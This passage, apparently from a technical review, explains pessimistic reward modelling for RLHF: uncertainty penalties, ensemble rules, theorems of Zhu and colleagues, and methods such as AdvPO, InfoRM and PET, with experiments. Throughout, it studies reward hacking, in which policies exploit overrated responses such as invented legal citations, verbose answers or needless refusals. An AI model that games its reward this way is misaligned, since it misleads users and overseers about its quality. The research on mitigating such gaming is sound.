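| Path | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dirt cells, 1 lava cell | −13 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −13 |
| 8 dirt cells | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

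The short path has the better mean and the long one has the better worst case, so the cautious robot goes round.

In simulations on grid maps with 5% lava, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward. The method also helped when lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on another, because the robot headed for cells that resembled the target on both. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because lava then had to be put in a familiar category.

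The method includes no information that lava is bad. The robot would avoid any unfamiliar terrain, including what the researchers call "a giant pot of gold".

### What else has to be true

Avoiding the unfamiliar helps under four further conditions: optimisation selects for overestimates, the reward model is most uncertain where it overestimates most, an acceptable alternative exists, and a bad error does more harm than a missed gain.

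Optimisation tends to select responses whose rewards are overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. But this alone does not justify a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty changes which response is chosen only if some scores are less reliable than others, because equally unreliable scores would all be lowered by the same amount and keep their ranking.

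Overestimates also do more damage than underestimates. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate loses at most

min over x of [best true value − estimate of x] + max over x of [estimate of x − true value of x].

Suppose the best of 1,000 responses is worth 5 and the reward model scores it accurately. If the model underrates 998 of the others by ten points each, the policy still picks the best response and loses nothing. But if the model gives a score of 6 to the remaining response, which is worth 0, the policy picks that response and loses 5 points. The formula also gives a loss of 5, because its first term is −1 and its second is 6.

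A penalty prevents this loss only if the reward model is uncertain about the response it overrates. Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and most policies have little data behind them, so a policy chosen by mistake will probably be both bad and uncertain. The direct evidence for language reward models is weaker. In Gleave and Irving's tests, disagreement among an ensemble's members predicted its error poorly. A penalty also does nothing about an error that all the members share.

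Rewards are relative, so the cautious choice depends on which action serves as the baseline. Suppose one sampled reward puts action A five points above action B, and another puts it one point below. If B counts as zero, A's worst case is −1 and the cautious choice is B. If A counts as zero, B's worst case is −5 and the cautious choice is A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines and got the best results with the average behaviour from Alice's original environment, probably because the test maps usually offered a similar route. For language models, the usual baseline is what the starting model would have written, which is a safe default for a recipe but a poor one for a legal question in a language the model barely knows.

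Whether a bad error matters more than a missed gain depends on what the reward measures. If each point below zero does three times as much harm as a point above zero does good, the uncertain response in the opening example is worth only 0.3 on average, and the certain one is better. An ideal reward would already include that harm, so its mean would need no adjustment. Bradley-Terry rewards do not include it, because they reflect how consistently raters prefer a response rather than how much is at stake. A trained policy also repeats its mistakes, so one mistake about what people want can affect all of a million conversations, whereas independent errors would average out.

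### Why one well-covered option can be enough

The mathematical case for pessimism does not depend on a taste for safety. Suppose each response has a score and an uncertainty u, and every true reward lies within u of its score. Choose the response with the highest value of score minus u, and call it A. For any other response B,

true reward of A ≥ score of A − u(A) ≥ score of B − u(B) ≥ true reward of B − 2u(B).

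The first and last steps hold because the true rewards lie within their intervals, and the middle step holds because A had the highest lower bound. So A is worse than B by at most 2u(B), however uncertain the remaining responses are.

B can be any response, and the one that gives the strongest guarantee may not be the one with the highest true reward. If the response with the highest true reward has a reward of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 1.5, comparing with it guarantees a true reward of at least −1.0. Comparing with another response whose true reward is 1.8 and uncertainty is 0.1 guarantees at least 1.6. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) makes the same argument for choosing among slot machines from a fixed record of past plays, and extends it to policies that take many steps.

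Choosing the highest score without a penalty has no such guarantee unless the scores are accurate for every option, because any option could be overrated. No dataset can cover every possible response to a prompt, but it may well cover one good way of responding, which is enough for the guarantee to hold for the pessimistic choice.

### The theorem for rewards learned from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a version of this result for reward models. They assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the n comparisons are fixed in advance. The ordinary method uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. The pessimistic method scores each policy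 by the lowest expected reward it gets under any weights near that estimate that are plausible given the data. This amounts to subtracting a multiple of the Bayesian head's uncertainty, calculated for the policy's average features, from the policy's estimated reward.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most

C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) · √(zᵀS⁻¹z).

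Here z is the best policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector, and S is the average of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over the comparisons, where z⁺ and z⁻ are defined as in the Bayesian head. If S has no inverse, a small extra term is needed. C is a constant, and γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a rater prefers one response to another.

The last factor measures coverage. It is small when the comparisons varied the features that distinguish the best policy from the reference. As long as it stays bounded, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit on the loss. The same result holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy the comparisons cover well. But the constants can be large. For example, 1/γ is about 150 if rewards can differ by up to 5 points.

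Zhu and colleagues also constructed a case in which maximum likelihood fails no matter how much data is collected. It has four responses and two relevant features. For example, suppose one feature is an invented court citation, with a true weight of −1, and the other is a closing summary, with a true weight of 0.1. Suppose also that 1,000 comparisons are between two responses that both contain the citation, one with a summary and one without. Only one comparison is between a response with just the citation and a response with neither feature.

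In that single comparison, the rater has a 27% chance of preferring the invented citation. The table shows the result if they do and the reward model has learned the right weight for summaries. The weight on citations would grow without limit, but Zhu and colleagues cap the size of the weights, so it stops at about 1.36.

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Uncertainty | Learned reward − 2 × uncertainty |
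|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation and summary | −0.9 | 1.46 | 1.00 | −0.54 |
| Citation only | −1.0 | 1.36 | 1.00 | −0.64 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Summary only | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Maximum likelihood picks the citation with a summary, which is one point worse than the best response, the summary alone. Another million comparisons of the first pair would not help, because both of its responses contain the citation. The average loss therefore stays above a quarter of a point. The pessimistic rule picks the summary alone, and its uncertainty keeps shrinking as the data grow.

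This success depends on the reference vector, because a pessimistic method preserves the flaws of a bad baseline. In the table, the reference is the response with neither feature. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data, which here is the citation alone, since it appears in all 1,001 comparisons. Relative to that reference, adding a summary is nearly certain to help, while removing the citation has an uncertainty of 1.00. With the same multiplier of 2, the pessimistic rule would then pick the citation with a summary, even if the rater had rejected the citation. The theorem still holds, because the coverage factor for the best response rises from 1 to about 32 and the limit on the loss becomes too loose to matter.

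The algorithm does not apply directly to neural networks whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties for moving away from the starting model have a similar effect, since they keep the policy where the reward model has data. Buckman and colleagues show that staying close to the policy that produced the data amounts to a crude penalty for uncertainty. This penalty applies to any departure, even one towards responses that raters have compared thousands of times. Training with it may therefore never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data, whereas a penalty based on actual uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates.

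### Correcting the mean instead

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates to remedy the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example of best-of-n sampling, quality accounts for half of the score of a familiar response but only a tenth of the score of a rare one. A familiar response that scores 2 should therefore count as 1.0 and a rare one that scores 4 as 0.4, so the familiar response ranks higher without any penalty for risk.

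This correction pulls unreliable scores towards the average, so a rare response that scores −4 moves up to −0.4. Pessimism would instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty, pushing the score further down. If the corrected means are right and the reward measures everything that matters, subtracting that penalty as well can only make the expected result worse.

The means are hard to estimate correctly. The *AISC team report*, a study of Bayesian responses to this problem, notes that the actions that look best usually lie far from the data, so the estimate depends heavily on prior assumptions about how reliable the proxy is. If the developer believes that the rare response's error is no larger than usual, its score of 4 becomes 2.0 instead of 0.4, and it ranks first again.

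Even a careful Bayesian would fail in the citation example. If the reward model starts with a normal prior on the citation weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one favourable verdict raises the mean to 0.41, and maximising expected reward still selects the invented citation. That choice is right on average if unknown features are good as often as they are bad. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a similar case, in which a robot is unsure which of two incompatible rewards is correct. Before anyone knows which is correct, both rewards favour pursuing the more probable one over moving back and forth between them.

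The disagreement is about which cases to plan for. The Bayesian choice does best on average over the cases that are likely under the prior, while the pessimistic theorem limits the loss in every case where the data cover a good policy. A developer who already knows that invented citations are harmful should put that into the prior. Pessimism is more useful for features nobody thought of, like Alice's lava.

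### When the best response is unfamiliar

A pessimistic policy can miss an excellent response because the training data contained nothing like it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave this objection a theoretical basis in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They compared three ways of choosing among k options from fixed data: ranking them by estimated reward, by that estimate minus a margin for uncertainty, and by the estimate plus that margin. In the worst case, all three lose about the same amount, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no method is close to the best on every problem, because doing very well on one guarantees doing badly on another. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise finds that a pessimistic algorithm needs as much data as one that plugs in its best estimates.

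These results seem to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who proved that pessimism has the best possible worst case up to a constant. The results differ because Zhu and colleagues include only problems where the data cover the best policy, while Xiao and colleagues also include problems where the best option has the least data. On those added problems, the pessimistic rule avoids the best option while the optimistic rule finds it.

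Xiao and colleagues still give a reason to expect that pessimism will usually do better. Suppose m of the k options have plenty of data and the rest have almost none. Pessimism does well if at least one of the m is good. Optimism does well only if every bad option is among them, since otherwise it may pick a bad option that nobody has tried. If the m options are a random selection, pessimism has the smaller bound on its loss with a probability of at least

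1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

That is 50% for one well-known option out of two, 83% for two out of four and 99.6% for five out of ten. These figures come from comparing upper bounds, but pessimism also had the smallest actual loss on most problems in simulations with many options.

Raters usually compare the outputs of a competent language model, which are far better than most possible strings of words. This strengthens the case for pessimism, since familiar responses are mostly reasonable. The advantage disappears when the starting model is consistently poor, because the familiar responses are then all bad.

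### Pessimism for fixed data, optimism for collecting it

When a policy can still gather new judgements, trying an uncertain response yields a judgement that improves the reward model. The earlier calculations leave out this benefit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how algorithms usually handle the two cases. With fixed data, they subtract a margin for uncertainty, because the policy would keep acting on an overestimate that no new data could correct. When they can collect more data, they add a margin so that the policy tries the options it has most to learn about.

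In the citation example, an optimistic policy would produce invented citations because they have a high learned reward and high uncertainty. If raters compared these responses with ones that had no citation, they would reject the invented citations 73% of the time. A hundred such comparisons would cut the uncertainty from 1.00 to 0.10 and almost certainly reverse the learned preference. A pessimistic policy would avoid invented citations from the start, but it would also avoid a useful feature that looked bad because of an unlucky verdict. It would then never collect the evidence to correct that mistake.

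*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes an optimistic training loop. In each round, a rater compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The algorithm refits the reward to all the comparisons so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and calculates the next policy from the raised rewards.

A bonus does not guarantee that the comparisons are informative. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that existing optimistic methods can keep collecting comparisons that leave the important differences in reward uncertain, so losses build up for an extremely long time. In the citation example, if optimism leads two successive policies to add invented citations, raters compare one invented citation with another and never show whether they prefer answers with citations to answers without them.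 Li and Yan instead choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the differences that matter most for improving the policy.

A developer can use both approaches in one project, using optimism to choose what raters see and pessimism to train the policy that the public will use. An overrated response then takes a few minutes of a rater's time instead of misleading a user. Separating the two doesn't protect users when they are also the raters, as on a public chatbot that learns from its visitors' votes, because every exploratory answer goes to someone who may rely on it.

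## Formulas for a pessimistic reward

A policy trains on one number per response, so a developer with an ensemble has to combine the members' scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed three rules for doing so. Write μ for the average of the members' scores for a response and σ² for their variance. The reward can then be

mean: μ,

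worst case: the lowest score that any member gives,

variance penalty: μ − λσ²,

where λ is the pessimism coefficient.

Suppose ten reward models score two responses to the same prompt, one suspect and one plain. Eight models give the suspect response 3 and two give it −1, perhaps because only those two learned to score invented facts low. All ten give the plain response 1.5. The suspect response's scores have a sample variance of 2.84, and the plain response's scores have a variance of zero.

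| Rule | Suspect response | Plain response | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.20 | 1.50 | Suspect |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.50 | Suspect |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.50 | Plain |
| Worst case | −1.00 | 1.50 | Plain |

The worst-case rule has no coefficient, but the size of the ensemble has a similar effect on how pessimistic the reward is. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of three averages 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54. A developer who adds members to get a better estimate therefore also makes the reward more pessimistic. The rule also uses only the lowest score, so the suspect response would get −1 whether one member or nine gave it that score.

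The variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so a value of λ that works for one reward model may be far too large for another.

### One expression behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a game against an imagined adversary. The developer starts with a distribution p over the possible rewards of a response. For an ensemble of ten, p gives each member's score a probability of one tenth. The adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, to make the reward as low as possible, but pays a price of β for each unit of KL divergence between the two:

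pessimistic reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)].

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Putting that Q back into the expression gives

−β · log(average of exp(−r/β) under p).

With β = 1, the adversary raises the total probability of the suspect response's two low scores from 20% to 93%. This cuts the average reward from 2.20 to −0.73, and the KL penalty adds back 1.27, so the pessimistic reward is 0.54. The plain response ranks higher with 1.5, which it keeps at any β because all ten members agree and shifting probability among them doesn't change the average.

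The formula returns the mean when β is very large, because the penalty keeps Q at p, and the worst case when β is very small, because Q can shift with almost no penalty. In between, the result depends on how many members dissent. If m of K members give the lowest score, the pessimistic reward exceeds that score by at most β · log(K/m). With β at 0.1 and two dissenters out of ten, the suspect response's pessimistic reward stays within 0.16 points of −1, however highly the other eight score it.

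If p is a normal distribution, the adversary's best move is to slide the whole distribution down. Lowering the mean by δ costs β · δ²/(2σ²), so the best slide is σ²/β, and the charge adds half of that back. The result is

μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). This explains the 0.78 in the table, since β = 1 makes λ one half.

Hahami and colleagues use this to set λ without tuning, by giving the adversary's penalty the same coefficient, β, as the policy's KL penalty. They acknowledge that the policy's penalty limits how far the policy moves while the adversary's limits how wrong the rewards might be, and that a developer could choose the two coefficients separately. Setting them equal makes the reward very pessimistic when β is small. For example, λ is 10 when β is 0.05.

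Setting a fixed limit ρ on the adversary's KL divergence, instead of adding a multiple of the divergence to the objective it minimizes, gives a different penalty. For a normal distribution, the pessimistic reward is then μ − σ√(2ρ). The penalty is proportional to the standard deviation, as in the theorem by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, so ρ does not need to change if every score doubles.

Training on one member's score alone would multiply the starting model's probability of a response by exp(r/β), before rescaling. When the two coefficients are equal, training on the pessimistic reward multiplies that probability by the harmonic mean of the members' factors, which the smallest factors dominate. For the suspect response at β = 1, the factor is 20.1 for eight members and 0.37 for two, so the harmonic mean is 1.7. Training on the mean score multiplies by the geometric mean of the ten factors, 9.0.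 The plain response's factor is 4.5.

### When the variance penalty goes too low

The exact formula and the variance penalty agree only when β is large compared with the spread of the scores. The table shows the results of both for the suspect response.

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |

At β = 0.25, the variance penalty puts the reward far below every member's score. This can happen because the formula assumes that scores are normally distributed, and a normal distribution has no lowest value. But eight scores of 3 and two of −1 are far from normally distributed.

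For this pair the error does little harm, since the plain response should win anyway. But the variance penalty also lowers a response's score when a few members rate it unusually high. Suppose eight members give a third response 1.4 and two give it 5.4. It has the same mean and variance as the suspect response, so at β = 1 the variance penalty again gives 0.78, although no member scored it below 1.4. The exact formula gives 1.62, just above the plain response. It would still give 1.62 if the two high scores rose to 50, while the mean would rise to 11.1. The exact formula therefore protects well when a policy finds a response that only a few members overrate.

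Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default, because a small ensemble gives little information about the shape of the distribution. With five members, the typical error in the variance alone is about 71% of its true value. Five members will also often miss the low scores that a larger ensemble would contain, so the exact formula gives too high a reward on average, and this bias grows as the spread increases relative to β. When using the variance penalty, a penalised reward far below the lowest member's score suggests that λ is too large or that the members have split into groups.

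### The mirror-image formula

Reversing both signs gives a formula that raises uncertain rewards:

β · log(average of exp(r/β) under p).

For the suspect response at β = 1, this formula gives 2.78, above the mean of 2.20. For a normal distribution it gives μ + σ²/(2β), so the bonus is the same size as the pessimistic penalty. It corresponds to the arithmetic mean of the ten factors above, which is 16.1.

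Hahami and colleagues derive this formula without an adversary. They shift all rewards so that the highest is zero, then treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is "optimal". They average this probability over the possible rewards and use Bayes' rule with the starting model as the prior. Because the exponential function gets steeper as the reward increases, a chance of a very high reward raises the average more than an equal chance of a very low one reduces it.

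The bonus comes from averaging exp(r/β) instead of the reward r. A developer who wants the highest expected reward should still use the mean, as in the earlier argument about the KL-penalised objective. The formula is better suited to choosing which responses raters compare.

### What the KL penalty charges for

Most of these methods compete with, or add to, the KL penalty that developers already use. That penalty also lowers the reward of individual responses. The policy in effect receives

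r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)),

so the charge depends on how much more probable a response has become than under the starting model. It does not depend on how reliable the reward is.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model can be larger for a response whose reward is well established than for one that no rater has checked. Suppose raters have compared thousands of recipes in verse and liked them, but the starting model gives a particular verse recipe only once in a million responses to a request. With β at 0.1, a policy that gives that recipe half the time is penalized 1.3 points for it. Now suppose the starting model gives a legal answer with an invented citation 10% of the time, and no rater has ever checked that answer. A policy that gives it half the time is penalized only 0.16 points.

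The method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) estimates which responses lie within the reward model's training distribution and restrains the policy outside it. In an experiment, the gold reward stayed high even at large KL divergences from the starting model, whereas policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty overoptimised at smaller ones. The distance at which the reward model's scores become unreliable evidently depends on the direction in which the policy moves.

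*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a different form of penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio π/π₀ rather than with its logarithm. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.1, overrating a response by one point multiplies its ratio by about 22,000. Under a purely chi-squared penalty of the same strength (half the chi-squared divergence times β), the same error adds 10 to the ratio. Errors therefore do much less damage, but the penalty still does not depend on how reliable each reward is.

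The model from which a developer measures the distance also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests "reference resets", which periodically replace the starting model in the KL penalty with the current policy. In theory, if training converges in each round, the optimum after i rounds is the same as if the developer had kept the original model and divided β by i. In practice, resets did better than lowering β in this way. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy near the good region reached in earlier rounds, while a weaker penalty around the original model lets the policy move away from it.

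The KL penalty has the advantage of not needing an uncertainty estimate, which could be wrong. If every member of an ensemble overrates the same response, none of the three rules will lower its reward, but the KL penalty still discourages the policy from producing that response much more often than the reference model does.

### A worst case for the whole policy

The worst-case rule can be needlessly pessimistic because it lets a different ensemble member set the reward for each response. Suppose a policy gives one response to each of two prompts. One member scores the first response 3 and the second −1, and another member scores them the other way round. The rule gives both responses −1, so the policy's average is −1, even though each member gives it an average of 1. The lower average would be right only if each member were correct about only the response it scored low.

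A developer can instead average each member's scores over all the policy's responses and then take the lowest average, which is 1 here. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* includes a method of this type, which trains the policy to maximise its worst-case improvement across a family of reward models that are all reasonably consistent with the recorded preferences.

In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) introduce AdvPO, which applies the same idea to the weights of a reward model's last layer and needs only one reward model. As with the Bayesian head, z is a response's feature vector and θ̂ is the vector of learned weights. AdvPO considers all weights within a certain distance of θ̂, where distance counts for more in directions the training data cover well. It then trains the policy against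 the weights in this region that are worst for the policy as a whole.

The worst case has an exact solution. Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of some reference responses, such as the ones that raters preferred. The policy maximises

θ̂ᵀg − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where b sets the size of the region and M summarises the features in the training data. AdvPO therefore keeps the KL penalty and adds a charge for moving the policy's average features in poorly covered directions. A single response loses reward if its features push the average further in the direction that the policy has already drifted, and gains reward if they pull it back.

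Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's penalty is never larger than the average of separate penalties on each response, because the length of an average vector cannot exceed the average length of the vectors. Suppose a policy adds one of four unfamiliar features to each response, using each feature equally often, and each feature would carry a separate penalty of 0.5. Penalising each response separately gives an average penalty of 0.5. If the four features are independent in the data, AdvPO's penalty is only 0.25, because no single set of weights in the region can produce the largest possible error on all four features at once.

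Averaging suits a developer who cares about the policy's average reward. It is less suitable when a single bad response can do serious harm. Errors in uncertain answers about medicine and cooking may offset each other in the average, but a patient who reads a wrong medical answer can still be harmed.

AdvPO also has a weakness in how it calculates M. The Bayesian head sums over the differences between the two responses in each pair, while AdvPO sums over the responses themselves. A feature that both responses share therefore counts as well covered even if no comparison tested it. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons between two responses that both contained an invented citation, the Bayesian head's uncertainty about the citation was 1.00. With AdvPO's matrix it would be about 0.03, slightly less than the uncertainty about the summary, which those comparisons did test.

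One comparison in the study uses the same uncertainty estimate in both ways. On 200 prompts from a dialogue dataset, AdvPO's response beat that of a policy with separate penalties 36% of the time and lost 24.5%. On 100 summaries it won 67% and lost 30%. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order reversed, and three people decided the ties and the cases where its two verdicts conflicted. But the policy with separate penalties did not have AdvPO's reference responses, which made a large difference. On summaries, AdvPO beat a version of itself without them 74% to 17%. It also beat ordinary PPO with reference responses 55% to 39%, so the references do not explain the whole gain.

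### Distance in the reward model's features

A penalty can also measure how unusual a response looks to the reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, calculate the mean m and covariance matrix S of the features of the starting model's responses. They then subtract from each reward a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance,

√((z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)).

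With one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several features, it also accounts for correlations between them, so a long response may be ordinary if it is detailed but unusual if it has little detail.

The feature penalty differs from the KL penalty when the wording changes but the content does not. If a policy always opens with an unusual greeting that has no effect on the reward model's features, the KL penalty still applies, but the feature penalty would be close to zero.

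The method depends on reward hacking showing up as unusual features. Miao and colleagues encourage this by training a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers. The training discourages InfoRM from keeping information that does not help to predict the raters' judgments. In tests with four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 had marked as reward hacking lay much further from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's features than normal ones did. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers were often normal responses, so a developer cannot simply add the penalty to an existing reward model.

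GPT-4 checked for only three signs of reward hacking: severe repetition, needless refusals and straying from the question. A fluent legal answer with an invented citation shows none of these, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it would be an outlier.

The feature penalty's advantage over a KL penalty on the same reward model was largest on ordinary requests. For prompts from a helpfulness dataset, GPT-4 preferred the response from the policy trained with the feature penalty in 51 to 62% of cases, depending on the language model, and the response from the policy trained with the KL penalty in 13 to 17%. For prompts from a harmlessness dataset, the figures were 30 to 33% and 24 to 28%. Miao and colleagues had found that reward hacking was more common on the harmlessness prompts, so the feature penalty may help mainly by restraining the policy less where the reward was already fairly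 reliable, rather than by stopping more reward hacking.

Miao and colleagues also present a proof that their penalty is equivalent to pessimistic training. One step replaces the worst case for the whole policy with the average of the worst cases for each response. These are not equal in general. In the two-prompt example, the worst case for the whole policy is 1 and the average is −1. The result supports penalizing each response separately, which is more pessimistic than AdvPO. Another step replaces the features of the raters' comparisons with those of the starting model's responses. This step assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws, but they answer the same prompt.

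With that substitution, the feature penalty has the same limitation as the KL penalty, which is that it doesn't shrink as raters compare more responses. If raters compare ten thousand recipes written in verse, the members of an ensemble should come to agree about them, and the variance penalty should shrink. The feature penalty would stay the same, because a verse recipe would be just as far from the starting model's usual responses.

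### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

The last approach makes the reward model itself pessimistic, so that policy training needs no separate penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their version PET. They first train an ordinary reward model, then continue training it to minimise

(average score of the best-of-n winners) − (average score of reference responses) + c · (loss on the recorded comparisons).

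At each step, the current reward model scores the starting model's responses. Training lowers the score of the highest-scoring response relative to a reference response, while the last term keeps the reward model consistent with the raters' judgments. As the scores change, other responses become the highest-scoring and have their scores lowered in turn.

PET uses the recorded comparisons, rather than a calculated uncertainty, to determine which scores can fall without adding much to the loss. In the citation example, the reward model learned a weight of 1.36 for invented citations from a single comparison, when the true weight was −1. Moving the weight from 1.36 to −1 would add only 1.1 to the total loss. Lowering the weight on summaries by the same amount would add about 590, because a thousand comparisons provide evidence about it. Lowering the winners' scores will therefore reduce the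 weight on citations long before it reduces the weight on summaries. The constant c controls how far the scores fall, and a small value can make the reward model contradict correct verdicts.

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee like that of Zhu and colleagues. If the network can represent the true reward, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other reward, as long as the comparisons cover the resulting policy. The constants are again large, with one factor of about 170 if rewards range from −2.5 to 2.5.

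PET was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies and reward models with about one billion parameters. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, judged each summary against one written by a person. With best-of-n sampling, PET raised the win rate from 28–34% to 37–39% for values of n from 16 to 128. The table shows the results with PPO.

| Reward model | KL penalty in training | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from the starting model |
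|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy collapsed when trained on the ordinary reward model's rewards, but not when trained on PET's. The policy trained on PET's rewards moved very far from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 114. This means that the logarithm of a summary's probability was on average 114 higher than under the starting model, so a typical summary had become roughly 10⁴⁹ times as probable. A strong KL penalty would have prevented such a large change, but a policy can evidently change that much and still write reasonable summaries.

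But the best result with PET was only 0.6 percentage points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. PET made the KL penalty unnecessary on this task, though its summaries were not clearly better by this measure. Its lead was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. There, PET without a KL penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with one and 95.0 for DPO. The model that graded these results had also labelled the training pairs.

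The guarantee does not explain why PPO succeeded without a KL penalty. It covers only best-of-n policies, and PET trained with n = 64, which by the standard formula corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2. PPO reached a divergence of 114, far outside the range where the reward model had learned to lower its scores. Lowering the winners' scores may also have weakened general biases that PPO would otherwise have exploited. A later version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, supports this, reporting that the ordinary reward model favoured long responses and that PET left little of that bias. If this explains PPO's success, PET should work well against flaws already visible in 64 samples from the starting model, such as excessive length, but poorly against flaws that appear only after long training.

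## Experiments on pessimistic rewards

To test a pessimistic reward, researchers train one policy on it and another on the ordinary reward, then compare their responses using a measure of quality that neither policy was trained on. Human judgements would be the most convincing measure, but most trials use a larger reward model or a set of benchmarks because these cost less. The policy trained on the ordinary reward also needs a well-chosen KL penalty, which limits reward hacking too. If the pessimistic reward comes from an ensemble, researchers should train a third policy on the ensemble's plain average to tell whether a gain comes from pessimism or from having more reward models.

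### The first trial with language models

Coste and colleagues ran the first such trial in 2023, using the design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In a second version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They trained five proxy reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same labels, varying only the random seed. These models scored responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and the researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a variance penalty.

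The best-of-n sampling experiments used n up to 12,500, corresponding to a KL divergence of about 8.4. All three rules raised the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but optimizing the lowest score or using the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 did not.

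These percentages overstate the gains because a gold score has no natural zero. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is 75%, but if you add one point to every score, the same rise is from 1.4 to 1.7, or 21%. Win rates avoid this problem. With noisy labels, the response chosen with the variance penalty had a higher gold score than the one a single reward model chose 58% of the time.

Under PPO, using the ensemble's lowest score as the reward or penalising variance slowed the decline in gold score but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped the decline without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required β = 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower. Disagreement within the ensemble helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the mean score,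 but only about 20% when it was trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that only some members overrated.

The comparison with the KL penalty is fairer than in many later trials, because Coste and colleagues chose the best β for each method, which was 0.01 for single reward models. At these settings, the policy trained with the variance penalty beat the single-model policies 60% of the time with clean labels and 63% with noisy ones. However, the researchers compared the policies after 3,000 training steps, when some single-model policies had already passed their peak performance. Stopping earlier would have narrowed the gap, though a developer without a gold reward model would not know when to stop. Validation loss is little help in predicting overoptimisation. Among five reward models trained in the same way, the one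 with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did.

The label noise probably made the task easier for ensembles than real data would. Human raters may consistently favour long or confident responses, and every member of an ensemble can learn that preference, whereas random label reversals do not favour any particular kind of response. The researchers also found it hard to produce overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling without the noise.

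The gold reward model also fails to detect some errors. When prompted for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model gave a long, repetitive answer. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a shorter one, but it placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is much closer and to the south.

### How much of the gain comes from averaging

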